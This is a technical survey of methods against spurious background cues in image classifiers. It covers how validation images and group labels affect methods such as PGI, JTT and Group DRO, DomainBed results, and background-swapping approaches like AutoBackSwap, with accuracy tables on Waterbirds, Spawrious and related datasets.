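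Validation images with new backgrounds show how well a network does without its usual cue, but not how well it does when the cue is misleading. A network that follows the background when it is one assigned to a class, and otherwise uses the object's shape, could get all of these images right and still fail when the background is misleading. For COCO-on-Places, the new validation scenes were oast houses, orchards and viaducts, which differ from the new scenes in the test set.

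In-distribution images with group labels let a developer measure accuracy on the minority group separately. In the datasets of Ahmed and colleagues, this probably reveals a little less than testing on new backgrounds, because the network has already trained on the minority backgrounds. It reveals much more in Waterbirds, where the minority images are systematically shifted because they show each kind of bird on the other's usual background. So even if group-labelled validation images work well on Waterbirds, that is weak evidence that they would be enough for COCO-on-Places.

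Without group labels, in-distribution images give only the weighted average above.

### Results with less informative validation images

Half of the validation images used for PGI's main results were systematically shifted. Ahmed and colleagues chose the settings again without those images, first using only images with new backgrounds and then only in-distribution images. They did not try selecting the penalty with group-labelled images. For each kind of validation image, the table shows the method they judged best on the shifted test sets. All figures are percentages.

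| Dataset | Validation images | Method | In-distribution | Non-systematic shift | Systematic shift | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | New backgrounds | PGI | 99.31 | 98.21 | 97.54 | 76.00 |
| Coloured MNIST | In-distribution | PGI | 99.69 | 63.62 | 58.18 | 11.81 |
| Coloured MNIST | – | ERM | 99.60 | 53.26 | 38.72 | 7.70 |
| COCO-on-Colours | New backgrounds | PGI | 85.78 | 51.02 | 38.85 | 15.71 |
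| COCO-on-Colours | In-distribution | Conditional MMD | 92.51 | 44.59 | 10.48 | 6.05 |
| COCO-on-Colours | – | ERM | 90.57 | 26.81 | 1.10 | 5.47 |
| COCO-on-Places | New backgrounds | Conditional MMD | 79.64 | 49.44 | 35.86 | 9.80 |
| COCO-on-Places | In-distribution | PGI | 80.99 | 47.63 | 31.91 | 9.59 |
| COCO-on-Places | – | ERM | 81.06 | 45.25 | 29.18 | 9.21 |

Choosing settings using validation images with new backgrounds preserved most of PGI's gain over ERM under systematic shift. The gain was 98% as large on Coloured MNIST, 75% on COCO-on-Colours and 94% on COCO-on-Places as when systematically shifted validation images were available. With only in-distribution validation images, these figures were 33%, 19% and 39%. Giving equal weight to new-background and in-distribution accuracy produced almost the same results as using new backgrounds alone.

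Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a developer who knows roughly how often unusual images will occur could weight the validation sets accordingly. Suppose a share $s$ of the images in use are systematically shifted and the rest resemble the training data. On COCO-on-Colours, the PGI network chosen with new backgrounds beats ERM overall if

$$85.78(1-s) + 38.85s > 90.57(1-s) + 1.10s,$$

which holds when $s$ is above about 11%. For the methods chosen with new backgrounds on the other datasets, the threshold is about 0.5% on Coloured MNIST and 18% on COCO-on-Places. On the COCO datasets, a developer who expects few recombined images would therefore be right to keep ERM, if all errors cost the same.

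### Choosing the method as well as its settings

The table is somewhat optimistic because the test results determined which method appears in each row. With in-distribution validation, PGI scored 2.81% under systematic shift on COCO-on-Colours. A developer might still have chosen conditional MMD on that dataset, since it also had the highest in-distribution accuracy. On COCO-on-Places, however, reweighting had the highest in-distribution accuracy but scored 29.39% under systematic shift, about the same as ERM. On Coloured MNIST, the nine alternatives to ERM scored between 99.61% and 99.71% in-distribution, while their accuracy under systematic shift ranged from 40.27% to 58.18%.

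Accuracy on new backgrounds is a better guide, but an imperfect one. On COCO-on-Colours, conditional MMD did best on new colours, with 55.02%, so a developer would probably have preferred it to PGI. Under systematic shift, however, it scored 27.36%, compared with PGI's 38.85%. Group DRO was more accurate than both under systematic shift, at 43.24%, but it recognised only 40.31% of the in-distribution objects.

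The gain on COCO-on-Places with in-distribution validation is also fragile. When Ahmed and colleagues gave PGI the true groups, its accuracy under systematic shift was 29.24%, almost the same as ERM's. With shifted validation images, the same groups gave 42.69%. In-distribution validation presumably selected too weak a penalty for the better groups to help. The setting it selected for the inferred groups seems to have done better partly by luck.

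### What "without shifted validation sets" means

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that one can improve on ERM without any systematically shifted validation images. Their results support this, but the larger gains depend on images with new backgrounds. To collect or create such images, a developer has to suspect that the background is the problem.

Ahmed and colleagues also used true group labels to design the partition network, which infers the groups. These labels came from 180 Coloured MNIST validation images (20 per class). They reused the design for the COCO datasets, but tuned one setting of the search separately on each dataset with a similar small set of images. Labelling 180 images takes little work, and none of these labels were used to train the classifier, but the labelling depends on knowing which cue to label, and that knowledge is the more important help.

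They suggest that developers could instead tune the partition by the accuracy of the final classifier, but did not test this. It would probably work only if classifiers that ignore the background scored higher on the validation images, which is mostly not the case with plain in-distribution images. The results therefore show that PGI can work without images of boats in canyons at any stage before testing, but not that it can work without any information about the spurious cue.

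### DomainBed and the case for ERM

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, the test suite on which IRMv1 and REx lost their advantage on coloured digits. In it, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz complained that researchers compared methods after choosing settings in different ways, sometimes without reporting how. They tested ERM and eight other methods on seven datasets, each with several recorded groups. They held out one group at a time for testing, tried 20 random settings per method, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

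Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways to choose settings. The first uses held-out images from the training groups. The second leaves out each training group in turn, trains on the rest, and averages accuracy on the groups left out. The third uses images from the test group, but they do not consider this a valid way to evaluate a method. The table gives test accuracy in per cent on CMNIST, on camera-trap photographs from new locations, and on average over all seven datasets.

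| Images used to choose settings | CMNIST, ERM | CMNIST, IRM | Camera traps, ERM | Camera traps, IRM | Average, ERM | Average, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training groups | 52.0 | 51.8 | 47.2 | 47.9 | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| Left-out training groups | 34.2 | 36.3 | 46.2 | 44.0 | 63.8 | 64.7 |
| Test group | 58.5 | 70.2 | 52.7 | 50.9 | 68.9 | 69.4 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three selection rules. On camera-trap images, choosing ERM's settings with test images raised its accuracy by 5.5 points, more than any method gained over ERM when both used the same rule. Comparing a method tuned on test images with ERM tuned on training images could therefore make the method look better than ERM when it isn't.

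CMNIST is the exception, with IRM beating ERM by almost 12 points when test images are used to choose settings. Colour matches the label in 80%, 90% and 10% of the images in its three groups. When the 10% group is held out for testing, colour predicts the label well in both training groups and in validation images drawn from them, but it is right for only 10% of the test images. When either of the other groups is held out, colour matches the label often in one training group and rarely in the other, so shape is the better cue, with an accuracy of about 75%. The average of 10%, 75% and 75% is 53%, close to what both methods score with ordinary validation. Holding out a training group for validation doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves only one group for training and an invariance penalty requires at least two.

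*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) likewise suggests that a spurious correlation in the validation images is a major reason many methods score lower on DomainBed. This is only a partial defense of the methods, because most users will not benefit from a method that works only when they can choose settings with images from the test distribution.

DomainBed is weaker evidence about PGI, which was not among the methods tested. DomainBed's groups are recorded, and on most of its datasets they differ in the style or source of the pictures, not in a deliberately misleading cue. Still, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that every method come with a rule for choosing its settings. They consider this choice a learning problem that requires assumptions about how the test data relate to the training data. Ahmed and colleagues report results under several rules, which helps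 readers judge PGI, but they leave the choice of rule to the developer.

### Group labels that return at validation

Several methods that infer groups during training still need true group labels to choose their settings. Yang, Zhang and colleagues point this out for JTT and LfF in *Change is Hard* (2023). They compared 20 methods on 12 datasets, including text and medical data, with and without these labels. With no group labels at any stage, JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 71.2%, 2.1 points above ERM's, compared with a 14-point gain in the original tests. On blond hair, JTT scored 48.3%, below ERM's 57.6%. Other differences in training may partly explain these weaker results, but much of JTT's reported advantage seems to depend on validation images with group labels.

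EIIL also depends on its validation images. Its developer uses them to decide how long to train the reference model, and tests by Huang and colleagues showed that biased validation images can make the wrong choice look better.

Yang and colleagues recommend choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class, which requires ordinary class labels instead of group labels. They compared each selection rule with selecting directly for worst-group accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points of worst-group test accuracy each rule loses, for two image datasets and averaged over six datasets of various kinds.

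| Rule | Blond hair | Cats and dogs | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Highest accuracy averaged over classes | 4.4 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 18.6 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

The worst-class rule is clearly better on average, but it helps mainly when accuracy drops more on one class than on the others. In the hair task, blond people are the rarer class and blond men are the smallest group, so poor accuracy on blond men also lowers accuracy on the worst class. In the cats and dogs task, where the classes are balanced, the rule made almost no difference.

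Choosing settings by worst-class accuracy would make no difference for the scene-only classifier on held-out images that resemble the Waterbirds training set. That classifier gets 95.0% of the landbirds and 95.0% of the waterbirds right, so its worst-class accuracy is as misleading as its average. The classes in the datasets of Ahmed and colleagues are also equally large and have equally strong correlations, so the rule would probably help little there too. It is a good rule for unequal classes, but it cannot replace information about backgrounds.

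Good results on Waterbirds without group labels call for further caution, because the usual validation set pairs each kind of bird equally often with both scenes, so even plain accuracy on it penalises reliance on the scene. If last-layer retraining used those images in the tests of Yang and colleagues, this may also explain why it reached 89.0% without group labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) also reports strong worst-group accuracy without group labels, on the condition that the validation images represent the test distribution. With group labels, the same method reached 89.8% on Waterbirds using about 60 labelled reference images.

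In their 2025 comparison, Park and colleagues used worst-group accuracy to choose the final version of every method, including methods meant to work without group labels. This treats the methods equally, but it probably overstates how well a developer without group labels would do.

### When labelled minority images are scarce

Group labels help less when the validation set contains hardly any minority images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender, April 2026) tests this situation. Most of its datasets have 800 training and 200 validation images. In the harder versions, the spurious cue matches the label in 98% of images, which leaves two validation images in each of two minority groups.

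Accuracy on ordinary validation images was almost useless for choosing settings. In one task, a network had to judge the brightness of a small square, and the brightness of the background was the spurious cue. It scored 97.5% on the validation images and 51.1% on a balanced test set. In detecting cancer in tissue images, where the cue was each hospital's colour cast, the scores were 99.0% and 55.3%. Random guessing would score 50% on both tests.

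Delzer and Bender therefore selected most models by the average of the accuracies in the four groups. With two images in a minority group, a single image changes this average by 12.5 points. A network that recognises half of all minority images has a one in 16 chance of getting all four minority validation images right. If a developer compares 50 such networks and their errors are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one will get all four right.

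Delzer and Bender found this kind of error in practice. One method removes the spurious cue from a chosen layer of the network. On one version of the blond-hair task, the first layer did best in validation, but the sixth gave the best test accuracy. On images of ovarian follicles, selecting one method's settings by validation accuracy was practically the same as choosing them at random when the group labels came from clusters outlined by hand with the help of SpRAy. On the squares, Group DRO did slightly better with inferred labels than with true ones, 64.2% against 61.3%. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mostly to unreliable selection.

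Averaged over the nine tests, accuracy across groups rose from 64.7% before correction to 68.8% with last-layer retraining and 71.3% with Group DRO. Both methods used true group labels, but the study applied them to networks that had already fitted most of the training images, which probably reduced their effect. The study did not test PGI, IRM or EIIL, so it is better evidence about choosing settings than about invariance penalties.

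The most successful method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, averaged 84.1% without group labels. It edits each image until the classifier's answer changes, and a teacher then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If not, the method adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. To choose when to stop training, it uses the share of edits on which the teacher and classifier agree. In these experiments the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. This gave the method information about the spurious cue that a developer with only biased images and their labels would lack.

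## When no training image breaks the correlation

Without the 240 images whose background doesn't match the bird, the Waterbirds training set has 4,555 images: 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. A classifier that uses only the background labels all of them correctly. Its loss can fall to zero in every group, however the groups are formed, so there is no difference between groups for an invariance penalty to reduce. The only groups left for Group DRO to balance are the two classes. PGI has no minority images to compare with the majority.

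Methods that infer groups would still produce a second group, but the scene would match the label in both, so comparing the groups would provide no information about the scene.

*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a thought experiment in which a developer renames the labels "landbird" and "waterbird" as "land" and "water". Every image keeps the same numerical label, but the classifier should now use the scene, and the bird is the spurious cue. An algorithm that receives only images and numbers can't tell the two tasks apart. Knowing the true groups settled which feature was stable in the two-feature example of Lin and colleagues, but it would not help here, because bird and scene agree in every group.

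In *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) had already tried both bird and scene classification on one set of training images in which bird type and scene were perfectly correlated. They changed only the validation and test labels between the two tasks. Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 34.3% for birds and 72.9% for scenes.

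### The cost of losing 240 images

In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer trained the same pretrained network on Waterbirds with and without the minority images. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Worst group, with minority | Worst group, without | All images, with minority | All images, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
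| ERM | 74.9 | 33.4 | 93.6 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 27.6 | 94.8 | 65.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7 | 15.1 | 94.3 | 60.1 |

Removing 5% of the training images lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy by more than 40 points. Last-layer retraining fell by 75 points and ended well below ERM. It normally relies on held-out images that break the correlation. Its low score suggests that it had none here, which would have led the new layer to give the scene more weight.

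On a similar version of the dataset, Liu and colleagues found smaller drops. ERM fell from 64.9% to 46.4%, Group DRO from 87.2% to 56.5%, IRM from 76.2% to 57.0% and JTT from 86.4% to 61.3%. The other three methods still beat ERM, so they don't always do worse than ordinary training. Their remaining advantage may come largely from balancing the classes, since reweighting the groups, which here amounts to reweighting the classes, scored 56.4%.

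The birds alone contain enough information for classification. When Liu and colleagues removed the backgrounds from both training and test images, ERM reached 83.0% accuracy in the worst group. But the ordinary training set gives a model no reason to rely on the bird rather than the background.

### Cutting out, filling in and recombining

One way to supply that reason is to make the missing pictures. Roder and Schweighofer's method, AutoBackSwap, does this in three steps:

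1. **Find the object.** An annotator lays a 16-by-16 grid over 287 training images and marks the cells that contain part of a bird. This took one person a little over four hours. A small network, the detector, learns from these grids and then estimates for every training image which cells contain a bird.
2. **Separate and fill.** A strict cut-off on the detector's estimates selects the bird, so that little scenery comes with it. A more generous cut-off removes the bird from the background, because a leftover wing could lead the next program to paint the bird back in. That program, AOT-GAN, is a network trained to complete pictures, and it fills the hole.
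3. **Recombine.** The method rotates, resizes and shifts a randomly chosen bird, pastes it onto a randomly chosen background, and keeps the bird's label.

Leaving out the rotation, resizing and shifting, the new image is

$$\tilde x = m_i \odot x_i + (1 - m_i) \odot g\big((1 - m'_j) \odot x_j\big), \qquad \tilde y = y_i.$$

The mask $m_i$ is 1 where image $i$ shows the bird and 0 elsewhere, and $m'_j$ is the larger mask for image $j$. The operator $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $g$ fills the hole.

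The method needs no background labels. It picks a class at random and takes the background from a training image of that class. Because waterbirds appear on water in those images, about half of the landbirds end up on water too. The background then no longer predicts the bird, so using it alone can't lower the loss below that of always predicting the overall share of landbirds. ERM trained on these composites relies more on the bird, much as it came to rely on shape when Ahmed and colleagues gave the minority digits other digits' colours. The trained classifier takes whole photographs and doesn't need the detector.

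On Waterbirds, AutoBackSwap's worst-group accuracy was 93.0% when the training set included the minority images and 92.2% when it didn't. Overall accuracy was about 95% in both cases. However, Roder and Schweighofer tuned every method on the version with minority images, partly by worst-group accuracy, and used the same settings for the version without them. The minority images therefore influenced AutoBackSwap's settings even when it didn't train on them.

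### Full outlines and two extra losses

The closest earlier method comes from Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*. It uses an outline or a box around the object in every training image and makes two kinds of extra picture. "Factual" images keep the object and replace its surroundings, for example with noise or shuffled pixels. "Counterfactual" images keep the surroundings and fill in the place where the object was. If the original label was $y$, the loss on a counterfactual image is

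$$-\ln(1 - p_y),$$

so a network that gives an empty lake a probability of 0.95 of being a waterbird incurs a loss of 3.0, compared with 0.69 at a probability of 0.5.

With only two labels, "not a waterbird" can only mean "landbird", so this loss also teaches the network to connect the empty lakes in the counterfactual images with landbirds. The scores that Chang and colleagues report on the usual Waterbirds training set fit this. Adding counterfactual images raised accuracy from 76.1% to 85.6% when bird and scene disagreed, but lowered it from 98.4% to 95.2% when they agreed.

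In Roder and Schweighofer's test, the method of Chang and colleagues reached 85.7% worst-group accuracy with minority images and 79.1% without them. The latter score is far above ERM's but 13 points below AutoBackSwap's. When a vision transformer replaced the convolutional network, the gap without minority images widened, with AutoBackSwap at 89.8% and Chang and colleagues' method at 45.5%, though nobody had retuned the methods for the new network. A likely reason is that Chang and colleagues keep the original images in training, where the scene still predicts the label perfectly, while AutoBackSwap trains on recombined images throughout.

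### Dogs and vehicles

Spawrious gives a more varied comparison. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. For the many-to-many design, the difficulty labels in the benchmark's paper don't match those in its code, and Roder and Schweighofer use the code's labels.

| Version | ERM | Group DRO | Factual and counterfactual images | AutoBackSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 89.1 | 91.9 | **93.3** | 88.9 |
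| One-to-one, medium | 34.5 | 54.9 | 70.4 | **72.5** |
| One-to-one, hard | 71.7 | 80.1 | 74.9 | **81.4** |
| Many-to-many, easy | 81.1 | 77.6 | 89.5 | **92.6** |
| Many-to-many, medium | 50.7 | 47.3 | 77.8 | **78.0** |
| Many-to-many, hard | 51.3 | 47.1 | **66.7** | 64.3 |

Group DRO beats ERM in all three one-to-one versions, where some dogs of every breed appear on a shared background. It does slightly worse than ERM in all the many-to-many versions, where no training image breaks the link between the pairs of breeds and their backgrounds. In those versions, the two methods that generate new images outperform ERM by 8 to 27 points.

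AutoBackSwap's lead over the earlier method mostly disappears on this benchmark. Both methods got their masks from SAM 3, but AutoBackSwap used only 400, reduced to coarse grids. As Roder and Schweighofer acknowledge, a developer who already has full outlines does not need to train a detector. The 400 grids represent cases where a model like SAM 3 fails, as it might on industrial or scientific images.

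They also built Spurious Vehicles, a dataset of 4,096 generated images that follows the many-to-many design of Spawrious. It shows sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road settings. Worst-group accuracy was 9.5% for ERM and 4.8% for Group DRO, both below the 25% expected from guessing. AutoBackSwap scored 87.2% with its own detector and 90.1% with full outlines, and the method of Chang and colleagues scored 87.5%. These three scores are too close to rank, given only three runs and spreads of 2 to 3 points.

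### How good the masks and fillings must be

The detector can be fairly rough, within limits. On Waterbirds without minority images, grids of 8 by 8 or coarser substantially lowered worst-group accuracy, regardless of how many images the annotator had labelled. Grids finer than 16 by 16 improved accuracy only modestly, and only with enough labelled images.

Including too much in the mask did less harm than including too little. Marking every cell that contained even one pixel of bird lowered worst-group accuracy slightly, while marking only cells the bird filled completely lowered it sharply. The narrower mask cuts off parts of the bird, such as the edge of a wing, and may leave them in the background, where they end up in pictures with the other label. The wider mask includes a rim of lake around each waterbird, which could in principle preserve the correlation but seems to matter much less.

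The choice of filling mattered least. The infilling model AOT-GAN gave a worst-group accuracy only about 2 points higher than filling the hole with shuffled background pixels or their average colour. Plain grey and random noise did worst. A developer working with unusual images, for which no good infilling model exists, therefore loses little by using shuffled background pixels or their average colour instead.

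### Painting new scenes

AutoBackSwap can only reuse scenes already in the training set. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) generates new ones instead. One pretrained model detects the object from its name, and another outlines it. A diffusion model, which produces pictures by gradually removing noise, then repaints the background to fit a written description. The pipeline makes four variants of each Waterbirds image, with ocean, lake, mountain and forest backgrounds, and discards any in which the detector can no longer find the bird.

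Before the network learns any labels, it learns to give variants of the same bird similar features. If $u$ and $v$ are the features of two variants of one bird, the loss for $u$ is

$$-\ln \frac{e^{\operatorname{sim}(u,v)/\tau}}{\sum_{n \neq u} e^{\operatorname{sim}(u,n)/\tau}},$$

where the sum runs over all the other images in the batch, including $v$, and $\tau$ is a setting that controls how sharply the loss separates similar features from dissimilar ones. The loss falls when $u$ is closer to $v$ than to the other images. Since $u$ and $v$ share a bird but not a scene, the network has to find the bird. After this stage, the network trains on the labels, for two epochs with equal weight on every group and then for four with Group DRO.

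Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5%, but this training set kept its minority images. Group DRO scored 91.6 ± 1.3% without any generated images, so most of the 92.5% can't be credited to the new scenes. The pretraining stage did seem to help the network use those scenes, since accuracy fell to 89.6% without it. It is also unclear which groups Group DRO used, because Yadav and colleagues describe labelling each variant by its new scene but list the variants under the old scene in their image counts.

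Their test on MetaShift, a collection of natural photographs, is more relevant here. In the training photographs, all the cats are on sofas or beds and all the dogs are near benches or bicycles, while the test photographs show both animals on shelves. When they generated images of cats outdoors and dogs indoors and then trained in the same way, worst-group accuracy was 81.7%, compared with 61.3% for ERM and 67.1% for Group DRO. Because shelves are associated with neither animal in training, this tests only non-systematic shift.

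### From composites to photographs

A duck pasted among tree trunks may have the wrong size, lighting and edges. Waterbirds can't show whether this matters, because its test images are also composites. Spawrious and Spurious Vehicles are better evidence in this respect, though their test images are not real photographs either.

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested the step to real photographs. They start from the observation that CLIP's features are roughly additive, with one part for the object and one for the scene. Averaging the features of one bird over $K$ random scenes gives

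$$a \approx v_{\text{bird}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_{\text{scene}}^{(k)}.$$

As $K$ grows, the second term approaches the same constant for every bird, so the averages differ only by bird. They then train the image network to output a bird's average regardless of the background. A last layer trained on Waterbirds without minority images then reached 91.8% accuracy in the worst group.

A control network trained on the same composites with ordinary labels reached only 71.4%. Its last layer then learned from the original biased images, which probably restored some reliance on the scene, so the low score probably doesn't contradict AutoBackSwap, which also uses ordinary training.

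In another experiment, Zaazou and Thomas replaced the averages with two arbitrary targets, one for each class. Worst-group accuracy was still 90.2% on composites but fell sharply on real-world tasks, in one case to 11.7%. A network can therefore learn to ignore pasted scenes and still perform very poorly on photographs. With the original averages, worst-group accuracy rose by more than 10 points on natural photographs of similar-looking birds and by 30 points on telling cars from trucks, even though the composites had included no trucks.

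Gains on photographs can also be small. On camera-trap pictures from new locations, the best combination Chang and colleagues tested raised a score for ranking the species correctly from 70.2% to 74.0%. That combination included a separate penalty on attention to the background.

### What someone has to know in advance

Group inference methods such as EIIL and PGI need some training images that break the correlation, but in principle nobody has to identify the spurious cue. Background swapping works without such images, provided that someone knows the background is the problem and can separate it from the object. Four hours of marking grids is little work compared with photographing ducks in forests, but the effort of finding out that the background is the problem is harder to estimate.

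Words can supply part of this knowledge. Petryk and colleagues use CLIP to locate "a bird" in each training image and penalise the classifier for responding to other pixels. This raised worst-group accuracy on their perfectly correlated Waterbirds from 34.3% to 56.7%. Liu and colleagues' method, SupER, also uses CLIP to separate the bird's features from the rest, and classifies using only the bird's features. It reached 79.7% without minority images, and between 79.9% and 87.4% on the six versions of Spawrious. The developer has to name the kind of object but doesn't need to suspect a particular cue.

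All these methods assume that the cue and the object occupy different pixels. On Coloured MNIST, cutting out a red 3 and pasting it elsewhere still gives a red 3. PGI could handle that dataset because some of its training images break the correlation. Petryk and colleagues give the example of judging a person's age when race is the misleading cue, where no mask can separate the two. Chang and colleagues suggest generating images with the cue altered, such as digits in random colours, but that requires knowing which cue to alter.

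In the hardest case, the training set has no exceptions to compare and the images have no separate background to swap. This would happen in the cancer task with hospital colour casts if every image with cancer came from one hospital and every healthy image came from another. A developer would then have to notice the colour cast and correct it, or obtain images with and without cancer from the same hospital.
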